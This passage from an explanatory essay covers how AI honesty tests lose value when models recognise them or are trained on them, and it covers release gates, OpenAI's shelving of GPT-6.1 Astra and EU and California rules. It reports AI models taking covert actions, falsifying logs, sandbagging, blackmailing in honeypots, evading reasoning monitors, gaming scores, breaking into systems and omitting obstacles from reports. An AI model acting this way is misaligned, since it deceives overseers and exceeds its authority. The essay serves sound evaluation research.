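To find out whether this recognition affects behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and rarer when they added such statements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that noticed the test and would behave worse elsewhere.

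The figures in the table put a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions came from the models recognizing tests. If the trained o3 would otherwise have taken a covert action every time it mentioned a test, recognition would explain 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its rate fell. For o4-mini, it would explain 5.5 of 8.4 points. The real contribution is probably much smaller, since the models would have been honest in most of these cases anyway.

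But this limit covers only recognition that a model puts into words, and a model that seldom mentions tests may still recognise them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model's internal representation of being tested does not necessarily match what it says about being tested. Artificially strengthening that representation made three open models mention tests more often, but the size of the effect varied.

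The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore counts how often models bring up testing unprompted, and separately asks them to tell test transcripts from records of real use, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The institute also notes that it may be unavoidable that models recognize some tests, because many involve high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet do in practice, which gives a well-informed model reason to be suspicious.

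Evaluation awareness can also increase without training for honesty. OpenAI and Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run, in which the model practised tasks and was rewarded for success. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, but the share of samples that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

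### Follow-ups in 2026

That run was part of o3's own training. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked at it more closely for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario will grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model decides it is in a test.

They compared a version of o3 from late in the run with the version OpenAI released, which had gone through the company's ordinary alignment training. The three environments below gave very different results.

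| Environment | Metagaming, late in the run | Metagaming, released o3 | Misconduct, late in the run | Misconduct, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Temptation to do badly on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model in the second row, which looks like a complete success, learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped putting its metagaming into words. In the last row, metagaming and misconduct rose together, so metagaming does not always improve a score.

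*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, another follow-up, reports that a model that had not yet had any alignment training reasoned explicitly about reward in the environments OpenAI and Apollo Research had used for their anti-scheming training. A model may therefore begin honesty training already in the habit of working out what earns a reward, and it can do well in the training for that reason alone.

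Apollo Research has continued to measure newer OpenAI models' awareness of being tested. The trade outlet Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Forkast reports 41.1% when the model reasons at length. These rates are far above the 4.5% and 5.5% of 2025, although the tests and settings may differ.

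No outside team appears to have repeated the 2025 study. A replication would need access to the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI gave Apollo Research only for the duration of the project.

### Filtering with a test instead of training on it

A developer can avoid some of these problems by leaving the test out of training and using it only to reject models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that this differs in kind from training on the test.

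In the post's example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, one with goals the developer did not intend. The test clears 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to any misaligned model that fails would make it pass.

If the developer penalises failure during training, misaligned models will most likely change just enough to pass. About 10% of the models that pass are then aligned, the same share as without a test. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and starts again with another randomly chosen idea, half of the models that pass are aligned.

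The post presents this as a limit on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Suppose most people who can translate a certain sentence into French speak French. Someone who asks strangers in the street to translate it will probably find a French speaker. But if they first put up a poster announcing the sentence and a large cash prize, they will get whoever looks up the translation, because the prize gives people a reason to prepare.

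Real developers are somewhere between the two. They use earlier results to decide what to try next, as the post concedes, and they usually aim for the best score they can get rather than stopping at the first pass. Repeated filtering also favours lucky readings, as in the example of the 27 candidate models. The post's main claim also depends on each new attempt being a fresh draw.

### Independent and persistent causes of dishonesty

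Suppose 30% of the models a developer trains are dishonest, and that a dishonest model passes the test 10% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time. Of 1,000 models, 30 of the 300 dishonest ones and 665 of the 700 honest ones pass. About 4% of the passing models (30 of 695) are therefore dishonest.

If each retraining is an independent draw, this figure stays at 4% no matter how many attempts the developer makes. The developer discards each failed model, and the next one has the same 30% chance of being dishonest as the first.

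But the cause of the dishonesty may lie in the training recipe, the combination of data, methods and settings that the developer uses every time. Suppose that 30% of recipes always produce dishonest models, the other 70% always produce honest ones, and the developer keeps the same recipe after a failure. A dishonest recipe gets at least one pass in k attempts with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 41% for five attempts. An honest recipe almost always passes by then. The share of dishonest models among those released is then

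0.3 × 0.41 / (0.3 × 0.41 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

With unlimited attempts, every recipe passes eventually. The share returns to 30%, and the gate filters nothing.

| Attempts allowed | Dishonest share of passing models, independent draws | Dishonest share, same recipe each time | Dishonest share of models that first pass on the last attempt allowed, same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 45% |
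| 3 | 4% | 10% | 94% |
| 5 | 4% | 15% | over 99% |
| 10 | 4% | 22% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 4% | 30% | – |

The last column shows why a developer should keep a record of failures. An honest recipe rarely fails, so a single failure raises the chance that the recipe is dishonest from 30% to 89%. If the next model from that recipe passes, the chance is still nearly 50%, but a reader who sees only the passing score would put it at 4%.

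A developer can restore the 4% by replacing the recipe after each failure with another chosen at random from the same pool. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the LessWrong post, similarly recommends using a good test to identify and drop bad training ideas. But a really different recipe is hard to find. A footnote to the reply points out that successive attempts may differ only in a few settings, and that even quite different ideas come from the same community and rely on the same internet data. Most real cases will therefore lie between the second and third columns.

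### When training on the test might still be better

The reply's main objection to the original post is that training on a test can make more models honest, even if it also makes the test less informative. It expresses this with Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is honest = (chance that an honest model passes ÷ chance that a dishonest one passes) × odds of honesty before the test.

In the worked example, the odds that a model is honest are 70 to 30 before the test. Passing multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which gives about 22 to 1 and corresponds to the 4% above. If the developer trains against the test until every model passes, the multiplier falls to 1, and dishonest models are as common among those that pass as among those the developer trains.

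Training could still be better than filtering if it reduced the share of dishonest models from 30% to below 4%, which means making about six in seven of them honest. If it made only half of them honest, 15% of the passing models would be dishonest, and filtering would have been better. The test can't distinguish between these outcomes because every model now passes it.

Filtering also costs more. In the original post's example, 18% of models pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. A developer that can afford only one or two has a stronger reason to use what it knows about honesty during training. The reply suggests that doing so may work best early, before a model is capable enough to see through the test and while its values are still easy to change.

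### Telling the possible results of training apart

The three possible results of direct training lead to different predictions about tests that played no part in it.

| Result of training | Tests like those in training | Recognisable tests of a different kind | Real or realistic use | Effect of removing awareness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General honesty | Honest | Honest | Honest | Little change |
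| Good behaviour on test-like prompts only | Honest | Often dishonest | Often dishonest | Little change |
| Recognition of tests | Honest | Honest | Often dishonest | More dishonesty |

The 2025 results do not fit any row perfectly. The large fall across 26 unfamiliar evaluations counts against purely narrow learning. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed o3's statements about testing, which shows that recognizing tests played some part. The smaller improvement on Chat Deception is consistent with that, but deception there still fell by more than half, so the training probably also produced some general honesty. xAI trained Grok 4.1 for honesty and published only its MASK scores, which correspond to the first column and cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

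*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives a clearer example of narrow learning. The researchers tested for misconduct with honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmail. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI assistant did not take the unethical option, and the model's rate of misconduct on the honeypots fell from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

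Neither kind of training reduced misconduct in a separate automated audit. Training on a different set of examples, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, produced equally good results on the honeypots with about 1/28 of the data, and better results on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

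They also disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only models on sale that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A gate that used only the blackmail test would not have detected this difference.

### Anthropic's check on automated fixes

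In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that shows how to check fixes on unseen cases. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misconduct in small open models. For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google, and each test had a different role:

1. The agents tried to improve the model's score on three parts of MASK. They knew the name of the benchmark but did not see its test questions.
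2. The researchers ran the leading methods on DeceptionBench, which they had never mentioned to the agents, and chose the method that did best.
3. They tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit in which another language model invents new scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns. They did not use these results to choose anything.

The separate third step guards against choosing a method that did best in the second only by chance. The researchers also tested the chosen methods on models up to 4.7 times larger.

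For all ten kinds of misconduct, the method that scored best on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. These methods also beat the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards, and that the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

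These results are more encouraging than those of Kutasov and colleagues, since training on one set of tests did improve behaviour on others. The variety of the tests seems to matter, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark. A developer that trains only to lower one honesty score is therefore using the approach that failed to generalise.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even under close supervision. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a higher score. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became the method that the researchers reported.

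In a second experiment, the agents worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and optimised its Petri score directly. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. The best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the target this time, so the 65% is weaker evidence of general good behaviour than the Petri results in the main experiment.

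Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The rise in o4-mini's covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8% suggests that some might not last.

### What developers disclose

Readers of a system card need to know how closely each test was related to the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) initially left this unclear. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and how a honeypot test related to the training. In the revision, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

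That warning applies to OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that Astra never did. The result shows that the known problem is much rarer on this test, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, because a developer will naturally try to fix a serious failure it knows about. Astra's true rate may also be above 0%. If the evaluation had 100 independent trials, for example, a rate of up to 3% would still be plausible.

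Anthropic also had incidents, and it admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. These tests will help with future models, but only as long as the company does not train on similar tasks.

Outsiders have questioned how much reassurance such cards can provide. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's verdict of "very low" risk goes further than the evidence supports, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. Its reasons include the model's awareness of being evaluated and the use of very similar models as judges.

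### Separate tests for training and for release

If a developer never trained on known failures, its test would remain very informative, but its model would still lie and users would be worse off. People would not accept leaving an ordinary fault unfixed. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick that gets a model to produce harmful content, but they object to it when the failure on the test is a symptom of a broader problem.

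A reasonable compromise is to keep two families of tests. Developers can train on the first family, run it as often as they like and study every failure. They use the second only to decide on release, after all training has ended.

The release tests need different scenarios and formats from the training tests, preferably written by different authors, as in the 2025 study. If a developer instead splits MASK's questions at random and trains on half of them, the other half will show whether the model memorised particular questions, but not whether it learned to be honest only on prompts in MASK's style. At least some of the release tests should come from real conversations, because a model that recognises artificial tests could pass both sets by being honest only when it recognises one.

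Once engineers train on what they learn from a failed release test, that test belongs to the first family, and the tester has to write a new one. The old cutoff may not suit the new test, as with xAI's changes to MASK, so the tester needs to run some earlier models on both tests to check.

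## The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules on release criteria

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it deceived users more than the previous model. No cutoff appears in the accounts of the decision, so the case is useful for comparing a fixed cutoff with a company's own judgement. Legislators and regulators have begun to set rules for how developers make release decisions, but the rules leave most testing details to the companies.

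### What OpenAI announced

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to TheWrap, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it communicated with users about the work it had done.

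Jain gave more detail in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. According to a Greek account of the interview, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether a model does what people want. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

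The model was better than its predecessors in other ways. It could complete more demanding tasks without help, wrote better, and was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist through obstacles. The two are hard to separate in training because a missing permission is also an obstacle. A model that has learned to finish the job whatever the obstacle may work around the missing permission and then leave that out of its report.

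OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. The decision is easy to confuse with several other incidents at OpenAI around the same time. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

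OpenAI does not appear to have published those results, the test questions, the score needed to pass, or the number of versions it tested. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Jain's "bar" was a cutoff that OpenAI fixed in advance, a requirement to do at least as well as GPT-6 Astra, or an overall judgement by the people in charge.

### A bar that moves with the last model

Comparing each new model with the previous one can let standards slip gradually. Suppose a model has a true dishonesty rate of 10%, and each of its next five successors is one percentage point worse than the one before. For each release, the developer tests the new model and the previous one on 1,000 new questions each, and blocks the new one only if it is significantly worse at the 5% level. A one-point rise is small compared with the chance error, so the developer would detect it only about one time in six. All five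 successors would pass about 40% of the time, leaving users with a model that lies on 15% of the questions.

A fixed cutoff of 12%, even without a margin, would stop that last model more than 99% of the time. A developer can also prevent the drift by comparing every new model with the same early one, or by releasing a new model only after showing that it is no worse.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

After shelving the model, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It would keep the same base model, the network before this later training, for future versions of GPT-6. The OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment showed that this kind of training can make a model more honest but can also make the tests less informative.

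OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Given OpenAI's plan, the new model probably has the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's summary of the test results. According to that summary, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

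A model that runs into an obstacle and leaves it out of its report is misleading the user about its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. There are several possible reasons why OpenAI released one model and not the other:

- The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra.
- GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better at staying within its authorised scope, and OpenAI may have considered that more important.
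- OpenAI may have added safeguards around the model that made the fault less dangerous.
- OpenAI may have applied a lower standard the second time.

With a published cutoff, readers could have ruled out the last of these by comparing two numbers. The summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which users already had. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the shelved model on the same tests would better show whether the retraining had fixed the problem.

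thezvi is less reassured than OpenAI by the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading and real tasks more challenging over time, so in his view a model that only matches its predecessor is losing ground. The increase in evaluation awareness supports the first half of this argument. It does not show how much the scores overstate the model's honesty.

The tests may also have changed. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed two tests of deception towards users, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". By 7 October, the deception section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for two smaller models, included "Blocker Deception" alongside the search test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a "Blocker Deception" test. The questions may differ even where the names match, so readers cannot tell whether the problems of a reused test or of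 a changed one apply here.

The shelving therefore shows that OpenAI's gate can stop a release, though some critics of voluntary commitments doubted that any company would hold one back. It leaves open how the company tests the next candidate. OpenAI could have tried one retrained version or 50 before arriving at GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would have launched the model either way.

### The case for judgement

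A cutoff on a single test covers only what that test measures. A cutoff on MASK would not detect a model that used an outside service without permission. It could also miss a model that is honest about the US poverty rate but dishonest about whether it ran a user's tests. GPT-6.1 Astra might have easily passed a MASK cutoff.

On the evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, Mint reports. Which model a cutoff favoured would therefore have depended on the test. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the two results, and a formula fixed before the tests could have settled that only if its designers had foreseen the disagreement.

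People who use judgement can also block the release of a model that meets every cutoff, based on evidence that has no score, such as a few disturbing transcripts or a fault that appeared only in internal use. A developer that has promised only to meet a number has less reason to look for such evidence, and may feel it has already done enough.

Judgement also lets a company consider what a model is for. A tendency to act without permission matters less in a chatbot with no tools than in an agent with access to a company's files. A single cutoff would be too strict for the chatbot or too lenient for the agent. xAI made a similar argument when it released Grok Code Fast 1, which shows that the reasoning is appealing but also easy to use as an excuse for a failure.

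### The case for fixed numbers

Outsiders can check a number, as a blogger did with xAI's cutoff before the company dropped it.

A cutoff that a company sets early is also harder to relax under commercial pressure. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent heavily on it and may have planned a launch date. OpenAI announced its decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it had presented new products in the past. Shelving the model then is some evidence that a company relying on judgement can resist this pressure.

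This evidence is limited, though. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company therefore still had new models to offer. It was also under public scrutiny after a summer of incidents, so releasing a model known to be more deceptive would have carried unusual risks. The public is also more likely to hear about a decision to withhold a model than about a meeting where managers persuaded themselves to release one.

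The statistical objection to judgement is that it can make a strict test lenient. Suppose a model whose true rate is exactly at the cutoff has a 5% chance of passing. If managers excuse half of all failures, even if they sincerely believe each excuse, the chance that the company releases the model rises to 5% + 0.5 × 95%, or 52.5%. More questions and a wider margin would hardly help, because managers decide after seeing the result.

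A published cutoff does not prevent this if the company keeps the right to make exceptions, as xAI did.

A company can combine the two approaches by using judgement to reject models that pass the test, but never to approve models that fail it. The model first has to meet the cutoff, with its margin, on one planned test. The company's safety staff then look at all the other evidence and may still refuse to release it. Since they can only turn passes into failures, the chance of a false pass stays at or below 5%. However, they will also block some good models. In the first section's example, a model with a true rate of 45% passes the test 93% of the time. If the staff wrongly reject one in ten such models, its chance of release falls to about 84%.

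OpenAI's decision would fit this design, because the company used its discretion to refuse a release. It would equally fit a system in which managers can overrule a test in either direction.

Any such gate also applies only to release. Jain said that OpenAI also wants its models to be safe inside the company, but that it has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A model that fails the gate can still do damage if staff use it as an agent with access to internal systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had therefore also required an alignment evaluation that could block wider use within the company.

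### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is the most detailed of the three sets of rules discussed here.

A company that signs this chapter must explain in a written framework how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers for four named risks, including loss of control. It defines the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities and may add propensities, meaning how the model tends to behave. A dishonesty rate measures propensity, so a company could include one, but tiers based only on capabilities would also satisfy this part of the code. The code does not prescribe any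 numbers.

The code requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the company's assessments, for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and for safeguards that may work less well than expected. This is broader than the margin used in the worked examples, which allows only for chance. The company chooses the size of the margin but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

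If the risks are not acceptable, the company may not go ahead. It has to take measures such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The code does not limit the number of rounds, so there is no fixed point at which the company must stop and reject the model. It also has no rule for combining a failed round with a later pass.

The code is stronger on test quality. It calls for large enough samples, attention to statistical significance and power, precautions to keep test questions out of the training data, and steps to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. It also treats repeating an evaluation under different conditions as good practice. Repetition helps show how stable a result is, but it also allows companies to choose the best run.

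### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

The law does not require a cutoff for deception, but it gives legal force to any cutoff a developer includes in its framework. This makes a published number more valuable to the public and riskier for the company. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to stay "below 50%" than a promise to use "overall judgement". The law may therefore encourage vaguer frameworks. xAI dropped its cutoff about six months after the law took effect, although there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

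A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Removing an important cutoff would count as a material change, but changing the test's questions or grader may not if the framework only names the test.

A large developer also has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and state how far outsiders took part in them. This duty does not apply to a model that fails and stays in the company, so the public may never see the failed results it would need to interpret a later pass. Under the European code, a company's full report on a model is similarly due when the model goes on the market.

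California also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as one, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a failed honesty test would not qualify.

| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
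| Numeric cutoff for deception | Not required. The company chooses its own measurable tiers for the main risks | Not required. The company describes its own thresholds |
| Disclosure of every test run | Not required | Not required. The company publishes summaries |
| Notice when a cutoff changes | Yes, if it is in the framework. The company sends the update to the AI Office within five business days | Yes, if the change to the framework is material. The company publishes it within 30 days |

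Both sets of rules depend on what companies put in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. Nearly all failed to set a quantitative risk tolerance or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting one another's practices.

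A company may do more than it writes down, so low scores on such a scale do not prove that its models are dangerous. But under SB 53, a regulator can hold a developer only to what is in its framework, and can enforce little if that framework sets no tolerance.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

An Illinois bill, SB 315, addresses audits of AI developers. Audits could partly make up for what published summaries leave out, because an auditor with access to a company's records can look for failed runs the company did not mention, as FDA inspectors do in drug laboratories.

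How much an audit achieves depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, and the framework does not limit re-runs, the company can test a model ten times, release it on the basis of one pass, and still comply. The auditor can add most if the framework specifies what a registered gate has to specify, above all the number of attempts.

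Unlike an auditor, an evaluator runs its own tests. The European code requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. A company could try to use the first exception for a series of closely related models, such as successive versions of GPT-6, by arguing that each was no more dangerous than the last.

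A second opinion is useful because evaluators can disagree, as they did about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but thezvi reports that an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio, also an outside group, found some improvements and some declines. These tests measured what the model can do, but the results of honesty tests could also vary between evaluators. A company that uses several evaluators would have to decide in advance whether a model needs a pass from all of them or from only one, as it would with several tests of its own.

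In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier development and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to embedding them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Meanwhile, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reports. OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company, according to Reporter.gr.

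An embedded evaluator could count test attempts and keep the release questions private, both of which are very hard to do from outside. The company's testing software could automatically send the evaluator a record of every run, so the count would not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. If the evaluator wrote and kept the release questions, the company could not train on them or use them to choose among versions.

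Even an evaluator who works in the company's offices cannot know how many other models failed if they see only the final one. If they run the company's own tests, the engineers may already have seen the questions. The agreement with the evaluator would have to cover records of abandoned runs, control of the held-out test set, and the right to publish a failure even if the company never releases the model.
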